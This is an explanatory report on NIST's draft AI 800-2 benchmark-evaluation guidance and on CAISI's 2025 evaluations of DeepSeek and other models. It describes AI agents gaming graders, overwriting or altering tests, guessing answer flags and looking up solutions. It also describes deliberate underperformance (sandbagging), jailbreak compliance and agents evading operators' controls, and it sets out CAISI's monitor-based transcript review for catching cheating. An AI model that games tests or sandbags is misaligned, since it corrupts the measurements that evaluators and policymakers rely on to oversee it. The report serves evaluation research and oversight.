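# CAISI's guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models (NIST AI 800-2)

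## Benchmark evaluations and the body that wrote the guidance

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is a set of draft guidelines for testing language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released it for public comment on 30 January 2026. Its nine voluntary practices range from stating the purpose of a test to reporting the results. Researchers and AI companies had already been running such tests for years, so the main question about the draft is how far its practices go beyond what they already did.

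### From test item to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators use to compare models. In an automated benchmark, software or a second language model marks the answers. A test item is one question or task in a benchmark, and a trial is one attempt by a model at one item. The basic vocabulary is now fairly settled, and most of it appears in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators that builds on the draft. The guide is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

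Suppose a benchmark includes the multiple-choice question "Which of these planets has the shortest day: (A) Mercury, (B) Earth, (C) Jupiter or (D) Neptune?" The evaluator's code puts the question in a prompt, the full text that goes to the model, perhaps with an instruction to reason first and finish with a single letter. The model writes a few sentences about rotation and ends with C. The grader, here a few lines of code, finds the last letter, compares it with the stored key and records a 1. If the model had ended with "Jupiter" and no letter, the grader might well have recorded a 0 for a correct answer. If the benchmark has 400 such questions and the model tries each one five times, there are 2,000 trials. If 1,500 of them earn a 1, the model scores 75%, compared with about 25% for blind guessing among four options.

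Many questions have no single right answer that a few lines of code could recognize. Another language model often grades the answers to these questions against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain. The grading model makes mistakes, and the International Network advises evaluators to compare its grades with human grades on a sample of answers.

Agent tasks are longer and leave more room for error. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and chooses its own next step. Suppose the task is to repair a small calendar program that miscounts the days in leap years. The model cannot open a file by itself, so it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and the loop. The scaffold sends the model the instruction and a list of available commands. The model replies with a command to display the code,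 and the scaffold runs it inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment where mistakes do no harm) and returns the output. The model edits a line, runs the program and reads the result, and continues until it reports that the job is finished or reaches a limit on the number of steps. The grader then runs tests that the model has not seen, for the years 1900, 2000 and 2024. A repair that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes for 2000 and 2024 but fails for 1900, so the trial scores 0. The transcript, the full record of the model's outputs and actions, shows where the repair went wrong.

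Models generate text partly by chance, so the same agent may repair the program on one trial and fail on the next. If it succeeds once in three trials, its average score is one third. Pass@3, which gives credit for any success in three attempts, gives a score of 1, and a majority rule gives 0. All three scores are correct. Pass@3 suits someone who wants to know whether a model can do a dangerous thing at all, while the average is more useful to a company that wants to rely on the agent every day.

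The evaluation protocol is all the procedures and settings behind a score, including the choice of items, the wording of the prompt, the scaffold around the model and the grading method. It also includes sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, because the way a provider batches requests can also change them. Evaluators who want to see a model's best performance try different prompts and settings, a process that CAISI calls "performance optimization" and the International Network calls "capability elicitation".

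Evaluators use test items about planets or leap years to learn about something broader, such as a model's knowledge of astronomy or its skill at repairing software. This broader thing is called the construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it claims to measure. Construct validity can fail because of a grading error, as with the grader that marks "Jupiter" wrong, or because a model finds a way around the task. An agent that found the hidden calendar tests in the sandbox and wrote a program that works only for those three years would pass without having repaired anything. This is evaluation cheating, which means scoring by a route the designers did not intend. Contamination is a separate problem in which the model has already seen the items or their answers, usually in its training data.

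Even an honestly reported score of 75% can mean two things, which NIST distinguishes in a companion publication on statistics, AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is the model's expected score on exactly those 400 questions, while generalized accuracy is its expected score on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy shows how well the model answers astronomy questions in general, but its estimate is more uncertain because a different 400 questions might have been easier or harder.

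These scores appear in academic papers and in system cards, the reports developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and tests. Benchmarks take few resources to repeat, which is much of their appeal. NIST acknowledged in its announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but recommended them particularly to organizations short of time, expertise or resources. Other evaluation methods include red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points, and studies with human participants.

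### NIST and CAISI

NIST is the US government's measurement agency, part of the Department of Commerce. It dates from 1901, keeps the country's official time with atomic clocks, and has played a large part in developing standards for data encryption, mobile networks and the internet, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Most of the standards and guidelines it writes are voluntary.

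The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to a hearing paper by the House Science Committee (2026). On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the office, which stayed inside NIST, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

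The Commerce Department made CAISI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing AI. CAISI was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems and work with the rest of NIST on guidelines and voluntary standards. These tasks came with no power to compel companies. By March 2026, however, CAISI's agreements with leading AI companies allowed it to examine models before and after release and to probe them in ways that the companies' terms of service would otherwise forbid, according to slides that NIST (2026) prepared for an advisory committee. The draft guidance draws on that experience.

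CAISI lost two directors in the months after the draft's release. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign a few days after he started as head of the office. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The next director, Chris Fall, left after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

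The office got its third name after President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September 2026. The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their reports, websites and correspondence. Its full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, at least until the government proposes another. Agencies need not rewrite historical documents, so the January draft can keep "AI" in its title. By 12 October the press was using the office's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. This report uses the older abbreviation, CAISI,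 for the office at every date since June 2025.

In November the Associated Press found that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the version in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). CAISI advises other evaluators on how to report their results, but it has published few of its own since June. It has continued to issue guidance. ExecutiveGov reported that in October CAISI and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or testing.

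### The Action Plan and the draft's status

The instruction behind the draft came from the White House. America's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, recommended more than 90 actions to federal agencies and named NIST in more than 25 of them. One section, on an "evaluations ecosystem", described rigorous evaluation as a "critical tool" for measuring the reliability of AI in regulated industries (quoted in IAPP, *White House unveils AI Action Plan*). It asked NIST to support the science of measuring AI models, publish guidelines and resources to help federal agencies run their own evaluations, and hold meetings at least twice a year where people could share what they had learned about building tests. The plan also gave CAISI a more political job, research on frontier models from China (White House, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

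NIST lists AI 800-2 as its answer to the request for guidelines for federal agencies, but the draft's audience extends beyond them. CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI systems, including developers, independent testers and anyone who deploys a model. A federal agency that tests a chatbot before giving it to its staff is in the last group, as is a bank that does the same. People who only read evaluation reports, such as procurement officers, are a secondary audience.

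The draft has no legal force. NIST labels it an initial public draft of "preliminary best practices" and hopes for voluntary adoption. The comment period ran for 60 days, to 31 March 2026. CAISI did not plan to publish the comments, although some commenters have published their own. Among other questions, NIST asked the public which of the nine practices were already established and which were only emerging.

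No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. When the International Network published its own guide in July, it still cited the initial public draft and relied on it heavily, referring readers to it for detail on settings, evaluation code and how to choose benchmarks. Other governments' testing bodies were thus using the draft as a reference before CAISI had finished it.

The practices could also spread through federal purchasing. In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that arranges much of the government's buying. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, CAISI will help GSA evaluate advanced models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and test systems in real federal work. The partnership supports USAi, a platform on which agencies can try different models, and the two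 bodies plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies to adopt. Around the same time, GSA circulated a draft contract clause that would give the government the right to evaluate the AI systems it buys, including for bias, truthfulness and safety. The announcement of the partnership did not mention the clause, and a GSA spokesman did not answer FedScoop's questions about what the evaluations would look like or whether GSA would publish them. If the checklists borrow from AI 800-2, a voluntary practice could become a requirement for winning a contract.

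CAISI said in January 2026 that it expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. On 24 November it released the initial public draft of SP 2400-801, on evaluating uplift, with comments open until 22 February 2027 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Uplift is the help a person gets from an AI system beyond what they could manage without it. Researchers usually measure it by giving some people the system and others only an ordinary resource such as internet search, then comparing how well the two groups do, whereas automated benchmarks involve no human participants.

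Evaluators nonetheless use benchmarks to study uplift. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. A Scale researcher said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that one aim was to learn how much uplift a novice could get from a language model. Scale reported only how accurately the models themselves answered. The roughly 30 models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best was near 67%. Accuracy alone does not show how much a novice could do with those answers, which is a question of construct validity.

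## How benchmark results were checked and reported up to 2025

Researchers had criticized benchmarks for years before CAISI released its draft in January 2026, and several groups had published detailed advice on building them and reporting results. In 2025 some of them also counted how often other researchers followed such advice. Readers can use those counts to judge how much of the draft was new.

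### What 445 papers defined and tested

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues asked whether benchmarks measure what their creators claim. The team, led from the University of Oxford, started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, most of them from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and the language model GPT-4o mini cut those to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

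The reviewers broke each benchmark into a phenomenon (their word for the construct), a task, a metric and the claims its authors made. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. A high score supports a claim about reasoning only if the problems require reasoning and the matching marks answers correctly.

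Most papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they measured. But about half of the benchmarks dealt with phenomena that have no agreed definition, such as "harmlessness", so two benchmarks could share a label and measure different things. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 32.4% compared models with people. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

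At least 27% of the benchmarks drew partly on data chosen for convenience, which can distort scores in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that students take without a calculator. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME does not predict how it would do with larger numbers, which language models handle poorly.

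The papers were weakest on statistics, with only 16.0% using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. If a model answers 300 of 400 questions correctly, it scores 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 79%. The interval reflects how much the score might change with a different sample of questions. Another model that scores 73% may be just as good, but a paper that reports only the two scores doesn't show this.

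These percentages are approximate. Two people independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, coding errors can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 78% and 16%. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. More importantly for a comparison with the draft, the review examined how people built and first reported benchmarks, while CAISI wrote mainly for people who run existing benchmarks and make different mistakes.

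The two kinds of work overlap, as Bean and colleagues' assessment of GSM8K shows. They turned their findings into a checklist with eight headings, from defining the phenomenon to analysing errors, and tried it on the benchmark. GSM8K's creators had defined their subject well and reported several runs with standard deviations. But they had not kept any questions secret, and models later did much worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because the originals had leaked into training data. The creators had also given their own model a calculator without making it part of the benchmark. Anyone who later ran GSM8K without one would have got a different score for reasons other than reasoning ability, and Bean and colleagues recommended that the benchmark itself specify such choices.

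### Faults in agent benchmarks

Agent benchmarks have more parts that can break. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) set two conditions for a sound benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. The team turned these conditions into a checklist of more than 40 points, with a further part on reporting. They applied it to ten open-source benchmarks that major developers had cited in releases between January 2024 and March 2025 or that had won academic awards.

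Seven of the ten benchmarks violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The researchers then ran experiments to measure the effect of particular faults.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline part) | Customer service under company rules | Inaction counts as success on requests the agent should refuse | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
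| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming jobs | The agent can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without doing any job |
| KernelBench | Fast code for graphics chips | Random test inputs miss edge cases and memory layouts | Correctness overstated by 31 percentage points |
| WebArena | Tasks on websites | Loose text matching and an unreliable grading model | Performance overstated by 1.4% to 5.2% |
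| OSWorld (Chrome part) | Use of a desktop computer | Live websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 percentage points too low |

A fault in τ-bench let an agent that returns empty replies score 38%, ahead of the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the simulated customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent refuses and leaves the booking database unchanged. The grader checks the database and sometimes looks for a required piece of text, so an agent that returns an empty reply passes because it also leaves the database unchanged.

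In SWE-Lancer, the tests were in a password-protected archive that the agent could access. The password did not prevent an agent from listing or replacing the files, so an agent could swap in a test that always passes. Part of WebArena's problem was its grading model. In one task, an agent must work out how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The stored answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the grading model marked it correct.

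The SWE-Lancer result shows the score a cheating agent could get. It does not show that any model earned its published score by cheating, although CAISI found evaluation cheating in its own tests the same year. For KernelBench, by contrast, researchers retested code that an earlier team had submitted and found that many of the passes were wrong. Earlier work on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of repairs to real software, also found that incorrect repairs could pass, which made 24% of the top 50 places on its leaderboard wrong.

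The checklist also helped reveal a flaw in CVE-Bench, a benchmark that some of the same researchers had built to test whether agents can break into websites through known weaknesses. In one kind of attack, the intruder makes a database pause and learns its contents from the delays. The grader searched the database log for the pause command without checking whether the database had executed it, so it passed agents that had only typed the word into a query. Correcting this lowered the success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

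Some flaws are too expensive to remove, and for these Zhu and colleagues recommended an estimate of the damage. Their example is BIRD, which tests whether a model can turn a question into a database query. A check of 500 of its tasks found errors in 11.65% of the stored answers. If *e* is that error rate and *p* is the agent's measured success rate, they estimate the true rate as

true rate = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × *p*

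because a faulty answer key may fail a correct query or pass a wrong one. An agent with a measured 60% then has an estimated true rate of about 58%, and the evaluator can put a confidence interval around that. The formula treats the two kinds of error as equally likely. With database queries this seems doubtful, since a wrong query passes only if it happens to produce the same wrong result as the key, and the correction is probably a little harsh on the agent. It is still more than most benchmark authors provided.

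### Why a sound benchmark can still mislead

A benchmark with no such faults can still mislead. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) collected about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticize quantitative benchmarks. They work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and wrote partly for regulators. The European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several places, including the classification of general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks.

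Some of the nine problems they describe are familiar, among them poor documentation, weak construct validity and contamination. Two cases show how misleading a score can be. An image model detected collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy, but it had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. In 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The model regularly solved problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later, which suggests that it had memorized the answers.

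Other problems on the list come from incentives and citation habits rather than test design. Companies use scores to attract customers and investors, so they have a reason to optimize for the test and little reason to publish weaknesses. Researchers face a similar pressure because a paper that reports a record score is easier to publish. Popular benchmarks often become standard through citation alone, without anyone having shown that they suit the purpose.

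Developers can also have an incentive to score low on tests for dangerous abilities, since a low score may spare them extra safeguards or regulation. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on such tests while maintaining their performance on harmless ones. This deliberate underperformance, called "sandbagging", cannot be detected from the score alone.

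The review shows the range of criticisms but not how common each problem is, because it started from well-cited critical papers, followed the references, and excluded most papers that proposed new benchmarks. It concluded that benchmarks were not ready to be the main means of assuring policymakers that a model is safe. It called for a standard way to judge whether a particular benchmark should be trusted for a particular use.

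### A standard for developers' reports

The public learned of most tests for dangerous abilities through system cards, which varied widely in quality. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for what such reports should disclose about benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. They came from groups including METR and SecureBio, two nonprofits that test AI models, and consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies.

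Leading companies cited their test results as evidence about a model's level of risk, but the details they gave varied between reports. OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for instance, included a version of ProtocolQA, a benchmark on laboratory procedures, that the company had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers can interpret the new scores only if the company documents the change. Earlier critics had found reports that compared a model with the average human without saying which humans, and reports that gave results only for a model with its safeguards switched on. A low score could also mean either that the model was weak or that the testers had not done enough to draw out its abilities, and readers often could not tell which.

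STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. A report should explain which threat a test is relevant to and what score would count as strong evidence that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability. It should describe the test items, how the developer graded them, the version of the model, the active safeguards and the methods used to bring out the model's best performance. For the results, it should give a suitable average or maximum with a measure of uncertainty, and compare the model with human experts or explain why it does not. Under the last group of criteria, which covers the developer's judgement, the developer should state its conclusion about the risk, what evidence would have changed it, how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

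Each criterion earns 1 point if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it does so partially and 0 otherwise. For uncertainty, a report earns 0.5 for giving a confidence interval or a similar measure, and 1 if it also gives the number of runs. A report that gives only "47%" gets 0, one that adds an interval of 42% to 53% gets 0.5, and one that also mentions ten runs gets 1, provided the figures are clearly labelled. Graders score most criteria separately for every test in the report. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short on any applicable criterion.

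STREAM requires the information to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human comparison that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. If publishing a detail could help someone build a weapon, the developer may leave it out, but it should give the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's confirmation in the report. Grades depend only on disclosure, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it well enough for outsiders to see the flaws.

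Five people tried a late version of the standard on two recent reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response. The only report graded in the paper was made up for illustration. The evidence that developers were inconsistent therefore consists of examples and earlier reviews, without a count of how many system cards left out details such as the number of runs.

### Published advice and common practice by December 2025

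By the end of 2025, published advice already covered each of the draft's main subjects. Bean and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues had told benchmark authors to state what their benchmarks measure, justify the choice of tasks, guard against contamination and report uncertainty. STREAM covered prompts, tools, scaffolds and sampling settings, at least for chemical and biological tests. Older advice included a reproducibility checklist that machine learning conferences had used since 2019, a 2024 paper by the researcher Evan Miller on error bars for model evaluations, and guidance from the UK's AI Security Institute on drawing out a model's abilities.

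This advice was scattered, and much of it was not written for people running existing benchmarks. A federal agency that wanted to run one on a chatbot would have had to combine recommendations for benchmark developers with recommendations for companies that publish system cards. A 2025 checklist for rigorous capability evaluations by Patricia Paskov and colleagues, which also covered parts of reporting, probably came closest to a complete guide. NIST AI 800-2 added a single text from a government measurement body for evaluators of every kind, though some of its individual recommendations already existed elsewhere.

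Authors followed some of the advice far more often than the rest. Zhu and colleagues' assessments of the ten agent benchmarks give these totals:

| Reporting practice | Benchmarks that followed it (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Publish at least part of the data | 10 |
| State how the test relates to the ability of interest | 10 |
| Publish the evaluation code | 9 |
| Describe efforts to prevent or correct flaws | 8 |
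| Compare with people or another non-AI baseline | 6 |
| Take measures against contamination | 3 |
| Plan regular updates to the tasks | 1 |
| Report statistical significance | 1 |
| Report the score of a trivial agent | 1 |

The high figure for code suggests that others can often run the benchmarks, but published code may not be enough to reproduce the scores in the original papers. In a 2024 study cited by Eriksson and colleagues, Anka Reuel and colleagues examined 24 leading language model benchmarks and found that only four came with scripts to replicate the results. No more than ten included repeated evaluations or reports of statistical significance.

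There is less evidence about developers. They commonly named the benchmarks they used and published the scores, and several of the largest regularly reported tests for dangerous abilities. They disclosed contamination, the overlap between test and training data, less often. Another study in the European review found such reports for only 9 of 30 models. McCaslin and colleagues say that methods and uncertainty figures were frequently missing, but they don't give a rate.

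Cost explains part of this pattern. Ten runs of a long agent task can be expensive, and Bean and colleagues accepted that some authors could not afford confidence intervals. But an interval that reflects only the choice of questions needs one run and a short formula, and when McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers, a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. Commercial pressure is the more likely reason for leaving out steps that take so little work. An interval can show that a record score is not clearly better than the previous best, and a contamination check can cast doubt on the score itself, so a developer that knew the advice might still have preferred to omit both.

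## What CAISI met in its own evaluations in 2025

While running its own benchmarks in 2025, CAISI encountered several of the faults that academic reviewers had found in other people's work. NIST says the January 2026 draft reflects CAISI's experience evaluating frontier models. Two publications from 2025 describe much of that experience: an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a study of how agents had cheated in CAISI's tests.

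### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its revision R1-0528, and the newer V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, presents the work as a response to the Action Plan's request for research on Chinese models. Axios reported in *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) that no government agency had published such a broad comparison before.

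CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of them to measure performance and the rest mainly to test security and political censorship. The public ones included SWE-bench Verified, three mathematics contests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies and kept them private.

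In December 2025 CAISI gave scores for six of the seven models on eight benchmarks, as a comparison for its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
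| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
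| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

In its summary, NIST said the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. That percentage appears to be relative, since Opus 4 led V3.1 by 12 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, which is 22% of V3.1's score. The best American model also differs by benchmark, and V3.1 scored higher than Opus 4 on GPQA and both mathematics contests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind", which fits the two hacking benchmarks much better than MMLU-Pro, where V3.1 was about one point behind the leader. Small differences mean little. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so Opus 4's 7-point lead over V3.1 there is about three tasks, and the table has no error bars.

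The gap was wider on security. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique to get round the models' safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American ones to obey hostile instructions designed to divert them from the user's task. NIST also reported that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. The rates were still fairly low, with V3.1 repeating such narratives in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, against 2% to 3% for American models, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

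CAISI found that one American model, which Axios identified as GPT-5-mini, performed about as well as DeepSeek's V3.1 across the 13 performance benchmarks and cost 35% less on average, despite the reputation of DeepSeek's models for being cheap. CAISI compared the cost of completing tasks, so a model with a low price per word could still be expensive if it needed more words or attempts.

The 69-page report described the benchmarks and methods and defined "weighted tokens", the unit in which CAISI sets an agent's budget for a task. Ticong also wrote that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and not through the vendors' services. That can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4. Because CAISI ran DeepSeek's models locally, any filter DeepSeek adds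 to its own service did not affect the results.

A reader with enough hardware could therefore repeat the public tests on the open models. Cybench was the easiest to repeat because CAISI had published its version of the benchmark and the accompanying agents on GitHub. Testers from the UK, the EU and Australia used them in a joint exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

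Nobody outside CAISI could rerun its private benchmarks, as the developer Eric Hartford, who publishes models without the usual safety restrictions, complained in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He also called the evaluation "advocacy research" and argued that CAISI should have included more open models and older American ones. The essay is a polemic and gets some things wrong, such as the claim that CAISI compared prices per token. The point about private tests is fair, but models may learn the answers if the tests are published. An evaluator can ease the problem by describing private tests in detail and showing a few sample items.

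Public benchmarks can also be hard to reproduce. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. In a May 2026 evaluation of a later DeepSeek model, CAISI attributed this to probable differences in the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the scaffold and the token budget. CAISI noticed only in late 2025 that it had also been running the benchmark with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, staff worked this out from transcripts that other evaluators had posted, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a configuration.

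CAISI called its DeepSeek results preliminary and said that including a model was not an endorsement, as MeriTalk reported. Such cautions are easily lost in news coverage. Tom's Hardware reported that the American companies had won every test, although the announcement said "almost every".

### Unintended solutions in agent tests

The two largest gaps between GPT-5 and V3.1 were on the hacking benchmarks, which test agents. CAISI reviewed its logs from both benchmarks and SWE-bench Verified to check whether agents had passed legitimately. CAISI researchers Hamin and Edelman presented the results in December 2025.

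CAISI defined evaluation cheating by its effect on the measurement. According to *AI models can cheat on evaluations*, the background chapter of the study, whether a model cheated depends on the evaluator's intention, not on whether the model broke a stated rule. If an agent looks up the answer to a hacking puzzle when nobody has forbidden it, its score still doesn't measure hacking ability.

Hamin and Edelman distinguished solution contamination, in which the agent gets information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task. Solution contamination happens during the test, so it can affect even a benchmark that is newer than the model. Their figures for successful cheating are minimum estimates.

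| Benchmark | Fault in the measurement | Type | Share of logs with a pass due to the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solutions to old contest puzzles were available online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Later versions of the software, with the repair, were within reach | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | The tests accepted code that did not truly fix the problem | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
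| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | The grader checked for an effect on the target, whatever had caused it | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

The logs covered 14 models on Cybench and five on SWE-bench Verified, from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The cases were spread unevenly across models. On Cybench, CAISI found three successful cases for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for the others. All five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which tried 498 tasks, so they raised its score by one percentage point. On CVE-Bench, with only 15 tasks, several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic exploited the same few loopholes.

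Hamin and Edelman did not publish corrected scores. Counting every case they found as a failure would lower the overall pass rate by 4.8 points on CVE-Bench and by 0.3 points on each of the other two benchmarks. A 4.8-point change could reorder models with similar scores. In the table from the Kimi evaluation, Opus 4 leads GPT-5 by 1.1 points on CVE-Bench, where Opus 4 was among the models with unintended passes. Such passes could not explain DeepSeek's deficit on Cybench, where GPT-5 led V3.1 by 33 points and had three unintended passes across all its runs.

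Failed attempts were much more common. On Cybench, a model proves it has solved a task by submitting a secret string called a flag. All 14 models tried to guess a flag at least once, and some guessed in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, several models altered the tests, which gained them nothing because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. SWE-Lancer, one of the benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues tested, lacked this safeguard.

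Other researchers had found larger effects. When Scale AI, a company that also tests models, blocked access to a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, so any pass required cheating, and some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. More capable models generally cheated more. CAISI's low rates therefore apply to its own three benchmarks and the models of 2025, and newer models may cheat more. In July 2026 CyberScoop reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found that all five of the recent OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested had cheated on hacking tasks.

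### How CAISI reviewed the transcripts

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, and a spot check can easily miss behavior that occurs in one log in 300. It therefore had language models read the transcripts first. The system, described in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), ran on Inspect, the open-source software CAISI uses for its evaluations.

For each transcript, the system assembled a prompt for a reviewer model containing the whole record of the trial, the original grader's score and, where the benchmark supplied one, the intended solution. The prompt also included a rubric written for that benchmark. The rubric had a category for each known way of cheating, with examples of what did and did not belong in it, and an "other" category for anything unexpected. A separate flag marked cases in which the cheating had directly produced the pass.

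For each category that applied, the reviewer returned a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages, so that a person could go straight to the evidence. Three models reviewed each transcript independently, and CAISI counted a finding if their average confidence was at least 5. Scores of 8, 6 and 3, for example, average 5.7, so the finding would count.

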